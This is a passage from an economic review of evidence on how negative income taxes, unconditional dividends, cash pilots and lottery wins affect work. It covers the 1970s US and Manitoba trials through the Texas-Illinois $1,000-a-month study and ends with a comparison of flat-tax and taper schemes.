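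The experiments' substitution elasticities are much smaller than those from ordinary surveys, which averaged 0.28 for men and more than 1 for women. Robert Hall, an economist who commented on Burtless's paper, offered a good explanation. Surveys compare people on different wages, and people who like working tend to earn higher wages, so some of the apparent response to pay is a difference in taste for work. The experiments avoided this problem by assigning different rewards to similar people at random.

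The split between the two effects is even less certain than the total. To save money, the designers gave poorer families a higher chance of a low guarantee, since a generous plan costs most when a family earns little. Among Seattle-Denver husbands with a 50% taper, those on the lowest guarantee cut their yearly earnings by $962 and those on the highest by only $592, the reverse of what economists would predict. But 96% of the men on the lowest guarantee had previously had incomes below $7,000, compared with 26% of those on the highest. When Burtless adjusted for this, the lowest guarantee raised earnings by $753 and the highest reduced them by $1,994, though neither figure is precise because there were so few men in each income group.

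Orley Ashenfelter, who also commented on the paper, objected that simple comparisons in the final Seattle-Denver report showed no clear relation between the size of the work response and either the taper or the generosity of the plan. He suspected that the elasticities mainly reflected what economists had already believed. Price and Song report larger responses to higher guarantees but no significant differences between tapers. The trials are therefore good evidence that the plans as a whole reduced work, partly through an income effect, but weaker evidence of how much a particular taper adds to the reduction.

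### How much less people worked

Robert Moffitt (1981) explained in *The negative income tax* that the economists running the trials expected people to work less and wanted to know by how much. Two syntheses give similar estimates. The table below shows the change in hours worked per year, compared with families who were not offered the payments. The figures for each trial and the first average are from Burtless. The last row is from a 1985 survey by Philip Robins, as listed by BIEN, the Basic Income Earth Network, and assumes a guarantee at the poverty line and a 50% taper.

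| | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −21 (−1.2%) | −56 (−24.6%) | None enrolled |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | −56 (−2.8%) | −178 (−27.9%) | Too few |
| Gary | −114 (−6.5%) | +14 (+5.0%) | −112 (−30.0%) |
| Seattle and Denver | −164 (−8.8%) | −128 (−17.9%) | −144 (−14.0%) |
| Burtless, weighted average | −119 (−7%) | −93 (−17%) | −133 (−17%) |
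| Robins | −89 (−5%) | −117 (−21.1%) | −123 (−13.2%) |

In Burtless's average, husbands worked 119 fewer hours a year, about three full-time weeks, and wives worked 93 fewer, less than two hours a week. The wives' reduction was far larger in percentage terms, at 17%, because few of them had paid jobs and they averaged only about 550 hours a year. Robins found no evidence of a massive withdrawal from the labour force in any of the trials.

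In the Gary and the Seattle and Denver experiments, people who kept working put in only slightly fewer hours each week. Most of the reduction in work came from longer gaps between jobs, since a worker who lost a job could take more time to find the next one.

The Seattle-Denver reductions in work are the most precisely measured because the sample was so large. Nearly all the differences there are statistically significant, while many in the other trials are not. The Seattle-Denver reductions are also large because the payments were generous. The average guarantee was about 115% of the poverty line and the taper was about 50%, so more than half the families could earn over twice the poverty line and still receive something. Few governments would offer such generous payments to so many families, which limits how useful the results are.

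Even modest cuts in working hours can offset much of the money paid out. Two-parent families in Seattle and Denver received $2,700 a year more in benefits than families outside the scheme (in 1985 dollars), but husbands and wives together earned almost $1,800 less, so their incomes rose by only about $900. Since the taper replaced half of the lost earnings, the work reduction accounted for about a third of the extra cost. Hall preferred to compare lost earnings with total earnings, which makes the loss look much smaller, rather than with a scheme's net cost. Burtless's comparison with net cost is more useful for estimating how much a payment will raise families' incomes.

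### Did people work less, or report less?

Participants reported their own earnings and received more if they reported less, so they had an incentive to under-report that families outside the scheme did not. David Greenberg, Robert Moffitt and John Friedmann tested for this in Gary in 1981 by comparing the survey answers with the earnings that employers had reported to the unemployment insurance system. The employers' records showed no reduction in earnings, and much of the fall in employment disappeared too. A similar check in Seattle and Denver left the results for husbands and single mothers nearly unchanged but removed almost all of the wives' reduction in earnings. Price and Song put the average reduction per adult there at $1,600 a year as reported, and $1,000 after correcting for under-reporting (both in 2013 dollars).

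Burtless answered that false earnings reports cost taxpayers as much as real reductions in work. Ashenfelter replied that a real programme could use government earnings records, so that only a true change in work would raise its cost. Burtless noted that those records could arrive up to 18 months late, too late for monthly payments to poor families. This delay would be less of a problem for an annual dividend based on tax returns, though the dividend would respond more slowly than monthly payments when someone lost a job.

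Many families also left before the end. *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024) reports that the final samples were about a fifth smaller than the first ones in New Jersey and a tenth smaller in the rural trial. This could bias the results if the families who left differed from those who stayed. Families that earned too much to receive a payment had little financial reason to keep doing the interviews. If they dropped out, the remaining families would work less on average, whether or not the payments had changed anyone's behaviour.

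A 1990 study by Ashenfelter and Mark Plant found that two-parent families did not leave the Seattle and Denver experiments at random, and that their departures appear to have distorted the results (cited in Riddell and Riddell, 2021, *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax*). Price and Song cite other studies that corrected for attrition and still found a significant reduction in work. Husbands in Seattle and Denver probably did work less, but the 8.8% estimate could easily be several points too high or too low.

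A more basic problem in Seattle and Gary is that the groups differed before the payments began, though random assignment should have made them alike. Riddell and Riddell found that single mothers assigned to payments in Seattle had already been working less and were more likely to have been on welfare than those who were not. In Gary, the group assigned to payments had been about 11 percentage points less likely to be on welfare. Price and Song, looking at parents with at least two children, found that those offered payments in Seattle had been earning $1,400 a year less beforehand. They found no such imbalance in Denver, where the researchers ran the assignment separately and later. The main industries in Seattle (aerospace) and Gary (steel) slumped as the trials were starting, and families in the two Seattle groups enrolled at different dates, which may have contributed to the difference.

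### Welfare was the alternative

A single mother who was not offered a payment could usually claim Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main US cash welfare programme of the time. By law, it cut benefits by 67 cents for each dollar earned, although allowances for work expenses and other rules often lowered the effective rate. In Manitoba, welfare took back nearly every dollar. The trial could therefore let a mother on welfare keep more of each dollar she earned, which might make a job worthwhile for the first time. A mother with a job and no welfare gained a payment but kept less of each extra dollar. Averaging the two groups can hide both responses.

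Riddell and Riddell separated single mothers who had been working from those who had been on welfare. In Denver, the first group reduced their hours by about 10% and the second increased theirs by about 35%, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. In Winnipeg, single parents offered Mincome were about 14 percentage points more likely to have a job and worked 210 more hours a year, an increase of about a third. Under-reporting is unlikely there, because staff collected pay slips and filed participants' tax returns. When Riddell and Riddell allowed for the earlier differences in Seattle and Gary, they found no effect on single mothers in either city.

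This contradicts most earlier reviews. Karl Widerquist's 2005 survey, for example, reported a reduction of 15% to 30% for single mothers. The new result is convincing for Denver, where the two groups were similar at the start. The Winnipeg result is based on only 136 single parents, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. Neither result adds evidence about married couples, few of whom were eligible for cash welfare.

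A single parent who loses 65 cents or more of each extra dollar she earns faces today's equivalent of a high-taper alternative. She might work more if a dividend with a gentler taper replaced her benefits, but a dividend paid on top of them, with its own taper, would not give her that incentive.

### Three years is not for ever

The effects of a temporary payment can understate or overstate those of a permanent one. An extra $1,000 a year for three years adds much less to a family's wealth than $1,000 a year for life, so the income effect should be smaller. People also need time to change jobs or plans. On the other hand, a taper that lasts only three years temporarily reduces the pay people lose by taking time off, which Burtless called a sale on leisure. Someone who had always meant to take a few months off could do it while the government was replacing half the lost pay.

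The Seattle and Denver experiments offered some families payments for three years and others for five. Husbands in the five-year group reduced their hours by 13% at the peak, in the third and fourth years, about twice the reduction in the three-year group. The peak reductions were 27% for wives and 32% for single mothers. Robins and Richard West estimated that husbands needed 2.4 years to make 90% of their full adjustment, wives 3.6 years and single mothers 4.5 years, so three-year plans missed part of the response.

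Burtless and Greenberg found that people on three-year plans reacted more strongly to the taper than people on five-year plans, which fits the idea that people take extra time off while a temporary plan reduces what it costs them in lost income. Burtless concluded that the usual results understate the long-run response to a modest permanent scheme by no more than a third. Hall thought it was unclear whether the results were too high or too low. A permanent payment seems likely to have a larger income effect, since the five-year families responded more even at the same point in the trial. About 150 Denver families were promised 20 years of payments, which would have settled the question, but the government stopped paying them early.

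### A whole town

In most of the trials, participants were scattered among millions of people who were not enrolled. This allowed a clean comparison but left out two possible effects of a national scheme. If many workers cut their hours at once, employers might raise wages to attract them back, which would limit the reduction in work. But taking time out of work might also become more acceptable once neighbours were doing it, which would make the reduction larger. The American trials also enrolled few well-paid workers, so they provide little evidence about how people with higher incomes would respond.

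Dauphin was the only site where researchers could study a whole community. Calnitsky and Latner compared its households with households elsewhere in rural Manitoba, before and during the payments. The share with any wage income in a given month fell by 11.3 percentage points more in Dauphin. The fall was smaller among scattered rural households that received payments. Calnitsky and Latner attributed the 3.1-point difference, nearly 30% of the Dauphin effect, to living in a town where everyone could claim. The reasons people gave for leaving work were mostly caring for relatives, illness or disability, a lack of jobs, or studying. Young people and single-adult households made up a disproportionate share of those who left.

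The total is much larger than the 1% to 4% reductions in hours that researchers had reported for Winnipeg, but the two figures measure different things, and the Dauphin comparison was not random. It covers 147 households in the town, 100 rural households without payments and 45 scattered households with them. The 3.1-point difference is very uncertain because one side of the comparison has only 45 households. The study also leaves out farm families and cannot separate changes in wages from changes in attitudes. The Dauphin results are a reason to add something for community effects, but they don't show how much to add.

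### Forty years later

In the two years after payments ended in Seattle and Denver, the three-year participants worked and earned about as much as everyone else. Price and Song tracked parents up to 2013 by matching patterns of children's birthdays in the trial's records to Social Security data. The matches covered about half of the parents in families with at least two children.

After the trial, parents who had been offered payments earned about $1,800 a year (7.4% of average earnings) less than those who had not. They were 3.3 percentage points less likely to work in a given year and 6.3 points more likely to apply for disability benefits, though not significantly more likely to receive them. Most of the difference appeared between ages 50 and 60. The two groups' children did not differ significantly in any main outcome, including employment, earnings and disability claims.

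The payments in the 1970s had no measurable effect just after they stopped but a large one decades later, which is odd. Price and Song suggest that people who had saved some of the money or lost work experience stopped working sooner as they neared retirement. Their online appendix (2025) gives some support to the lost-experience explanation. A few years after the trial, people from the three-year group were in jobs that required slightly less reasoning, maths and language skill. Their attitudes had hardly changed, and men who had been offered payments were, if anything, more likely to agree that a man who refuses full-time work loses his family's respect.

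The estimate for Denver alone is less precise than the one for both cities but similar to it, so the flawed assignment in Seattle is probably not the whole explanation. Even so, Price and Song's estimate of the lifetime earnings loss, about $3 for every extra dollar of benefits, is large enough to need confirmation from another trial.

### How politicians read the results

Analysts used the results to predict the effects of President Nixon's and President Carter's welfare plans, neither of which became law. In 1986, Hall wrote that no subject was further from discussion in Washington than a guaranteed income. Burtless observed that the certainty that people would work less impressed policymakers much more than the evidence that the reduction was small.

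The finding on divorce did the most political damage. Lyle Groeneveld and colleagues reported that black and white couples offered payments in Seattle and Denver were about 40% more likely to split up, but found no significant effect among Hispanic couples. A plausible reason for the increase is that both partners could keep receiving payments after separating. In 1979 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked the GAO, the congressional audit office, to review the experiments. Charles Murray later relied on the divorce result in *Losing Ground* (1984), an influential attack on the welfare system.

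Later analysis weakened the finding that guaranteed incomes increased break-ups. *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, the proceedings of a 1986 conference, included Glen Cain's reanalysis of the data, and its overview chapter reported no consistent and reliable support for a large increase. Michael Hannan and Nancy Tuma, who had worked on the original estimates, defended them in 1990. The dispute was never clearly resolved, and one contested result from one trial is not enough to support a claim that guaranteed incomes break up families.

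The findings on work also influenced welfare design. Simulations that applied the Seattle-Denver responses to the whole country suggested that a steeper taper could increase total work, because it lowers the break-even income and leaves fewer people facing any taper. With a guarantee at the poverty line, a 50% taper would cover 39% of two-parent families and reduce hours across all two-parent families by about 3.5%. A 70% taper would cover about 15% of them and reduce hours by 0.9% to 1.5%, although those still receiving the payment would work less than under the 50% taper. According to Hall, policymakers explicitly used this argument to justify the welfare changes of the early 1980s. In 1981 the federal government raised the taper on cash welfare from 67% to 100%.

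The results hardly entered the debate in Canada. Inflation eroded Mincome's fixed research budget, and the project closed in 1979 without an official report. Researchers had digitised only part of the data, mostly from Winnipeg, which is why the Dauphin study did not appear until 2017.

### From a guarantee to a dividend

Every plan in these trials reduced the payment as people earned more, at rates of about 30% to 80%. The total effects therefore overstate how much people would cut their hours in response to an equal payment that was never withdrawn. Burtless's elasticities for husbands give a rough idea of the difference. A man who earns $15,000 would receive $3,000 from the $6,000 dividend with a 20% phase-out. That raises his income by 20%, which would reduce his hours by about 2.3%. The phase-out also lowers his gain from each hour of work by 20%, which would reduce his hours by another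 1.8%. The same $3,000 without a phase-out would reduce his hours by only about 2.3%.

If the guarantee stayed at $6,000, a universal dividend would pay him twice as much as the phased-out one, and the income effect alone would reduce his hours by about 4.6%, compared with 4.1% under the phase-out. People above the break-even income would also receive money and might work a little less. Removing the phase-out would therefore not necessarily increase hours, even before counting the tax that pays for the larger dividend.

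These elasticities come from poor families in the 1970s. A permanent dividend would probably have a larger income effect than three years of payments, though the sums would probably be smaller. A single $6,000 dividend is about 22% of the 2026 poverty line for a family of three, compared with an average guarantee of 115% in Seattle and Denver. None of the five trials included a group whose payments did not fall as earnings rose, so researchers had to calculate the income effect from differences between plans. They can measure it directly when payments have no phase-out.

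## How do unconditional payments without a phase-out affect work?

A payment with no phase-out can change how much people work only through the income effect. Researchers have measured this effect among Alaskans who receive a yearly dividend, people given monthly cash in trials, and lottery winners. Several studies find no change in work, but those with the best measurements find that people work less. Estimates of the marginal propensity to earn run from about −0.04 to −0.5, meaning each extra dollar received lowers earnings by 4 to 50 cents.

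### Alaska since 1982

Alaska pays nearly every resident, adult or child, a yearly dividend from a state fund that invests oil revenue. The dividend has usually been more than $1,000 since 1996, and it reached $2,072 in 2015. An average family gets about $3,900 a year.

Because everyone in the state receives the money, researchers cannot compare Alaskans who get it with similar Alaskans who don't. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, used a technique called synthetic control, which blends other states into an artificial Alaska:

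effect = employment rate in Alaska − (w₁ × rate in state 1 + w₂ × rate in state 2 + …)

The weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) are zero or more and add up to one. A computer chooses them to make the blend resemble Alaska before the dividend in employment rate, industries, and mix of ages, sexes and education levels. For employment, the blend consisted of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. Its employment rate from 1977 to 1981 was 63.9%, the same as Alaska's. If the two rates moved apart after 1982, the dividend might be the reason.

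After Alaska began paying its dividend, the share of people employed there stayed close to that of a comparison group built from other states, with an average gap of 0.1 percentage points from 1982 to 2014. To see how large a gap chance could produce, Jones and Marinescu repeated the exercise for every state and for other starting years, 1,836 times in all, and 94% of these comparisons produced a larger gap than Alaska's. Part-time work increased by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, with the largest rise among married women. Some full-time workers probably cut their hours, although some of the new part-timers may be people who would otherwise not have worked.

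Jones and Marinescu think two effects offset each other. Judging by studies of Swedish lottery winners, the extra income alone should have lowered the employment rate by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans spend much of the dividend locally, which gives shops and restaurants reason to hire, and studies of other local spending suggest a gain of about 1.0 point. The net effect would be a fall of about 0.7 points. The estimates by industry fit this explanation, as they suggest that people worked less in industries that sell to the rest of the country and that work hardly changed in those that serve local customers.

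But the data can't confirm it. The 95% confidence interval for employment runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, which includes zero, −0.7 and −1.7. The blend also uses only five years of data from an oil boom, and Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, which raised take-home pay. A 2018 study by Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn avoided some of these problems by comparing Alaskans with each other, using differences in family size and yearly changes in the dividend. It found that the dividend reduced hours. That design leaves out the effect of local spending, so both studies may be right. Alaska is good evidence that a dividend of $1,000 to $2,000 does not cause large numbers of people to stop working, but weak evidence that it has no income effect.

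### Casino profits and fuel subsidies

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, opened a casino in 1997 and has since paid part of the profits to all its members, whatever their income. In *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (2010), Randall Akee and colleagues compared Cherokee parents with their non-Cherokee neighbours before and after the payments started. They used a survey that had followed 1,420 local children, about a quarter of them Cherokee, since before the casino opened. Each adult member received roughly $4,000 a year. Cherokee parents did not become less likely to work, but the survey included only a few hundred Cherokee families, so the comparison could easily have missed a small cut in hours.

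Iran began paying cash to nearly its whole population in late 2010, when the government cut subsidies for petrol, electricity and some foods. *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) puts the payment's initial value at about 28% of median income per person. By 2012 it was worth about $40 a month for each person. The study followed households over time and compared those for whom the payment was a large share of income with those for whom it was a small share. It found no evidence that people worked less, and some evidence that women and self-employed men worked more.

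Iran's payment was much larger than Alaska's relative to income, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because Iranians were paying far more for fuel and electricity at the same time. The reform therefore made them richer by less than the full payment, and inflation then eroded the payment's value. The result applies to a dividend that partly compensates people for higher prices, and is less informative about one that comes on top of everything they already have.

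### $1,000 a month for three years

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the largest recent American trial, which covered 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois with household incomes of no more than three times the poverty line. Two non-profit organisations paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 received $50 a month. The average household had an income of about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by around 40%.

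OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paid for $24 million of the almost $40 million in transfers, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has often argued that AI may make some form of basic income necessary. Research grants, including some from two US government agencies, paid for the study's design and analysis.

The organisers tried to keep recipients from losing other benefits. They excluded households that received disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing. Illinois passed a law that protected food assistance, cash welfare, childcare help, Medicaid and energy assistance. In Texas the payments could still reduce food assistance, but not Medicaid or energy assistance. The trial therefore comes close to measuring a pure income effect.

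People who received $1,000 a month were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job, worked about 1.4 fewer hours a week, and earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group, a reduction of roughly 5%. Their partners cut their hours by about as much as they did. Survey answers put the fall in total household income, leaving out the payments, at $4,200 a year. Vivalt and colleagues think $3,300 is more realistic, because people's estimates of their total income tended to exaggerate the fall. The two groups' payments differed by $950 a month, or $11,400 a year, so the marginal propensity to earn was:

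recipient: −$1,800 / $11,400 ≈ −0.16
household: −$3,300 / $11,400 ≈ −0.29

Researchers who looked only at the recipients would have missed nearly half of the response.

The estimated effect also depended on the data. Employment fell by 2.2 percentage points in survey answers and by 6.6 in employers' reports to the state, and the 3.9 figure combines the two. In the 1970s trial in Gary, the effect on work disappeared when employers' records were used, but here those records showed a larger effect. They leave out gig work and most self-employment, but the surveys found no sign that recipients had moved into such jobs. The 3.9 figure comes from a 2025 revision of the study. The first version, from 2024, reported 2.0 points, which is the figure in news articles from that year.

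Vivalt and colleagues tested whether cash payments let people hold out for a better job, retrain or start a business, as supporters often hope. Recipients' jobs did not improve on any broad measure, and the results rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business but were not significantly more likely to start one. Recipients in their twenties may have studied a little more, but that result could be due to chance. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. Their spells without a job lasted 0.8 months longer on average than the comparison group's 7.8 months. They were happier in the first year, but that difference had disappeared by the third.

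The effect on work grew during the three years but seemed to shrink near the end, when recipients were looking for jobs more actively. Earnings fell more for people who had been above the poverty line, people without children and people without a degree. Work also fell more among people in their twenties, and more in Texas than in Illinois. Texas had lower living costs, a thinner safety net and faster job growth, so it is hard to say which of these mattered.

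### Why other American pilots look more encouraging

In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which gave $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the thirty that were randomised trials with published results on employment, payments raised the share of people with a job by 0.8 percentage points on average. This seems to contradict the Texas and Illinois results.

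Only four of the thirty paid 500 people or more, and small trials give very uncertain answers. If a city pays 100 people, follows another 100, and finds that about 60% of each group has a job, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points in either direction. Averaging many such results gives a more reliable answer, but only if the trials are sound. Dropout, which weakened the 1970s trials, is a risk here too, because people who aren't receiving money have little reason to keep answering surveys. Averaging doesn't remove the bias this causes. In the $1,000 trial, the $50 payments helped keep 96% of participants answering the main survey two and a half years in.

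*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the advocacy group Economic Security Project, reviewed over 40 pilots and concluded that cash strengthens employment. It based this partly on substantial rises in full-time work among participants in nearly 60% of the programmes it assessed on that point. But the memo mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. In the $1,000 trial, for example, incomes rose in both the recipient and control groups as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Following only the recipients would have made the payments appear to raise earnings, when they actually reduced them.

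The size of the payments probably explains some of the difference as well. Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid residents $400 a month for nine months, and the evaluation found no significant effect on work. Baby's First Years, a trial in four American cities, gave 400 low-income mothers $333 a month for six years and 600 others $20 a month. It found no significant effect on whether the mothers had a job. In Compton, California, though, where payments averaged $450 a month for two years, recipients' other income fell moderately. Few people can afford to leave a job for $400 a month, especially when they know the money will stop.

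### Germany, Finland and Kenya

In Germany, a charity paid 122 people €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years from June 2021. The recipients were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had middling incomes. Sarah Bernhard, Sandra Bohmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that they worked about 40 hours a week on average, the same as a comparison group of about 1,580, and were more likely to change jobs or take up further education. This is the most encouraging result from a rich country for a payment of this size, but 122 people are too few to detect a cut as small as the 1.4 hours a week in Texas and Illinois. Because everyone in the trial lived alone, it also could not test whether people work less when a partner's pay can make up for it, or whether partners cut their own hours.

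In 2017 and 2018, the Finnish government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month in place of an unemployment benefit of the same size. This did not raise their income while they were out of work, but they could keep the money if they found a job. Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen calculated in *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022) that this reduced the participation tax rate on a full-time job by 23 percentage points. Days worked did not change significantly in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, but the government had by then tightened the rules for everyone else on unemployment benefits, so the payment may not be the cause.

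The Finnish trial gave jobless people no extra money, so it can't show that a basic income does not reduce work, though it is often cited as proof of this. It does show that large cuts in the participation tax rate may do little to get unemployed people into work in the short run, perhaps because many of them have health problems or lack skills that employers want.

In the longest trial, in rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is paying all adults in 44 villages about $22.50 a month for 12 years. Adults in 80 other villages received the same amount for two years, those in 71 villages received about $500 at once, and 100 villages received nothing. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in *Universal Basic Income* (2023) that after about two years, people in the paid villages were working as much as those in villages that received nothing, but had moved from working for wages to running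 their own small businesses.

In the Kenyan trial, villages promised 12 years of payments started more businesses than those promised two, although both had received the same amount so far. The promise of future money had changed what people did. Most adults were very poor and could not easily borrow, so cash allowed them to buy stock or tools and earn more. An American or German worker with a credit card has much less to gain in this way. The trial is valuable for its length, but its findings on hours of work are weak evidence of how a dividend would affect work in a rich country.

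### What lottery winners do

A lottery prize is like a permanent dividend because the winner can invest it and draw an income for life, whether or not she works. Because prizes are random, researchers don't need to run a trial to study how the money affects work.

Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, linked tax records to American lottery wins from 1999 to 2016 and found that an extra dollar of unearned income reduces a household's earnings by about 50 cents. They compared each year's winners with people who won later, since both groups buy tickets and are otherwise alike. Winners' wages fell by about $3,600, or 10%, in the first year after the win and stayed lower for the five years the study followed them.

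Turning a prize into a marginal propensity to earn takes two steps. Golosov and colleagues first estimated that every extra $100 of after-tax winnings lowers household earnings by $2.34 a year. They then worked out how much yearly income a prize provides if the winner spreads it evenly over the rest of her life:

yearly income = prize × [r / (1 + r)] / [1 − (1 / (1 + r))ⁿ]

r is the interest rate after tax, which they set at 2.5%, and n is the number of years until age 80, counting both the first and the last. A 50-year-old who wins $100,000 has 31 years and can draw about $4,560 a year. If her household's earnings fall by the average amount, $2,340 a year, the marginal propensity to earn is −2,340 / 4,560, or about −0.51. The researchers checked the assumption that winners spread the money evenly against the interest and dividends reported on their tax returns, and the two methods gave very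 similar results. For each extra dollar, earnings fall by 50 cents, taxes on those earnings fall by 10 cents, and the household spends 60 cents more.

That average combines very different responses to smaller and larger prizes. Among people who won between $30,000 and $300,000, household earnings fell by more than $5.50 a year for every $100 won. That is more than the $4.56 a year that a 50-year-old could draw, and many of these winners were probably spending the money faster than the formula assumes. Among people who won over $1 million, earnings fell by less than $1 a year for every $100 won, because people who have already stopped working cannot reduce their earnings further.

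Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, found a much smaller response in Sweden. They matched lottery players who had the same chance of winning each prize, so only luck separated them. Winners' earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize each year for more than ten years, so someone who won a million kronor (about $140,000) earned 11,000 kronor less a year, about 5.5% of average earnings. Including spouses' earnings raises the response by 23%, to roughly $1.35 a year for every $100 won, compared with $2.34 in America. Cesarini and colleagues used a model of lifetime work to estimate an after-tax marginal propensity to earn of −0.17 for a 20-year-old winner and −0.04 for a 60-year-old, who has few working years left to cut.

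A 2001 survey of Massachusetts lottery players by Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote produced an estimate of −0.11, which economists used for years. Golosov and colleagues argue that the earlier American studies missed part of the fall in earnings and overstated how much winners gained. When they measured earnings and winnings as those studies did, they got similar results. Their estimate is therefore the better one for American lottery winners, and the gap between America and Sweden is probably real. Golosov and colleagues warn against using one country's estimate to predict what people will do in another.

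### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Payment | Fall in earnings per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Golosov and colleagues, US | Lottery prizes | About 50 cents, household |
| Vivalt and colleagues, US | $1,000 a month for 3 years | 29 cents, household; 16 cents, recipient |
| Imbens and colleagues, US | Lottery prizes | 11 cents |
| Cesarini and colleagues, Sweden | Lottery prizes | 4 to 17 cents over a lifetime, after tax |

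Part of the gap depends on how much of the money people use at once. Economists usually assume that people spread a windfall over their lives. On that assumption, a 30-year-old promised $1,000 a month for three years should use only about 10% of it during those years and save the rest. Applied to the $950 monthly difference, that is about $1,140 a year. Dividing the $1,800 fall in a recipient's earnings by $1,140 would give a marginal propensity to earn of about −1.6, which is not believable. Vivalt and colleagues divided by the whole payment instead, because they found that recipients saved almost nothing. People seem to treat monthly cash as spending money and a large prize as savings. A dividend that arrived every month would probably affect work from the start, even among people who doubted that it would last.

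The effect on work also varies with income. For every $100 of winnings, household earnings fell by $1.33 a year in the poorest quarter of American winners and by $3.13 in the richest. But for the same amount won, the poorer winners were more than twice as likely to stop working, since they had less pay to give up. Most pilots enrol only people on low incomes, while a universal dividend would also go to well-paid workers, so the pilots may understate how much total earnings would fall, even if they measure poorer people's response correctly. However, $12,000 is a small addition to a salary of $150,000, and many people on such salaries may not change their hours for it.

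When a whole state or village receives a dividend, local businesses gain customers and hire, which can hide any reduction in work caused by the payments. This may have happened in Alaska. A trial that pays one household in several thousand has no such effect on hiring. A national dividend can't be counted on to have it either, because extra spending mainly raises prices if most people who want jobs already have them, and a tax that pays for the dividend takes spending power from someone else.

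### What trials leave out

A permanent dividend could let people retire earlier, choose a lower-paid career or stay at home longer with a child, which few could do on a payment that ends after three years. The lottery studies are the best guide to these choices, but lottery players may differ from other people, and most winners were already settled in a career. Nobody knows what a teenager who expects $12,000 a year for life would choose to study or do as a first job. A generation of Alaskans has grown up with a dividend, but the amounts are too small to settle the question.

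Like most of the 1970s trials, the recent ones in rich countries can't show how wages and attitudes to work would change if millions of people cut their hours at once. In every trial, a government, charity, research funder or technology company supplied the money, and recipients did not pay a new tax on their wages to finance it.

The $1,000 trial enrolled no one over 40. Older workers could respond differently because a dividend may let them retire a few years sooner, although Jones and Marinescu found no sign that Alaska's dividend had a stronger effect on people over 55. Vivalt and colleagues gave more weight to the trial's later years, partly because its first year coincided with the pandemic.

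### The fall in earnings from two dividends

Suppose a worker who lives alone earns $20 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, or $40,000, and gets a permanent dividend that doesn't affect her hourly wage or count against any benefits. The low estimate is that each dollar of the dividend reduces her earnings by 10 cents, which is close to the Massachusetts figure and within the Swedish range. The high estimate, from Golosov and colleagues, is 50 cents.

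fall in earnings = dividend × size of the marginal propensity to earn

| Yearly dividend | Low estimate (−0.1) | High estimate (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 (5 hours a year, 0.25% of pay) | $500 (25 hours, 1.25%) |
| $12,000 | $1,200 (60 hours, 3%) | $6,000 (300 hours, 15%) |

With a $1,000 dividend, the two estimates differ by half a week's work a year, so the choice between them hardly matters for a payment of Alaska's size. It matters a great deal with $12,000. One estimate then implies a 3% fall in hours, which is smaller than the fall in the Texas and Illinois trial. The other implies a 15% fall, which is larger than the reduction among husbands in any of the 1970s trials. The Texas and Illinois trial's household figure, −0.29, implies that her pay would fall by about $3,500, or 9%.

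These are averages, and few workers would cut exactly 300 hours. In the Texas and Illinois trial, most of the reduction came from people who had no job, while those who kept working changed their hours very little. A 15% fall might therefore mean that about three in twenty full-time workers were out of work at any time. The average worker would still be better off, with $46,000 ($34,000 in pay and $12,000 in dividends) instead of $40,000 in pay.

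American lottery winners paid 10 cents less in taxes on their earnings for each extra dollar they received. At that rate, a $12,000 annual dividend would also cost the government $1,200 a year in lost taxes for each recipient, a tenth of the payment.

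## Does a universal dividend remove the trap, or move it into the tax that pays for it?

Recipients in the recent cash trials did not have to fund the payments, but a national dividend needs a permanent source of money. If that source is a tax on wages, the tax can discourage work as much as a phase-out would.

### Two schemes with the same result

Suppose a country pays every adult a guarantee, G, and funds it with a flat tax at rate t on all earnings, E. An adult's income after the payment and the tax is:

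net income = E − t × E + G

A neighbouring country has a negative income tax with the same guarantee, which it withdraws at the same rate. Someone who earns less than the break-even income, G / t, receives G − t × E and pays no tax:

net income = E + (G − t × E)

This is the same sum in a different order. Above the break-even income the payment is zero, and the neighbouring country taxes only the earnings beyond that point, again at rate t:

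net income = E − t × (E − G / t) = E − t × E + G

The result is the same at every level of earnings. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a rate of 30%, the break-even income is $40,000. The table shows what people have left in both countries and under two other schemes. One pays $12,000 only to people who earn $20,000 or less, and the other pays it to everyone and is funded from sources other than wages. The figures exclude existing taxes.

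| Yearly earnings | Universal, 30% tax on all earnings | 30% taper, then 30% tax above $40,000 | Cut off above $20,000 | Universal, no tax on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $26,000 | $26,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $52,000 |
| $80,000 | $68,000 | $68,000 | $80,000 | $92,000 |

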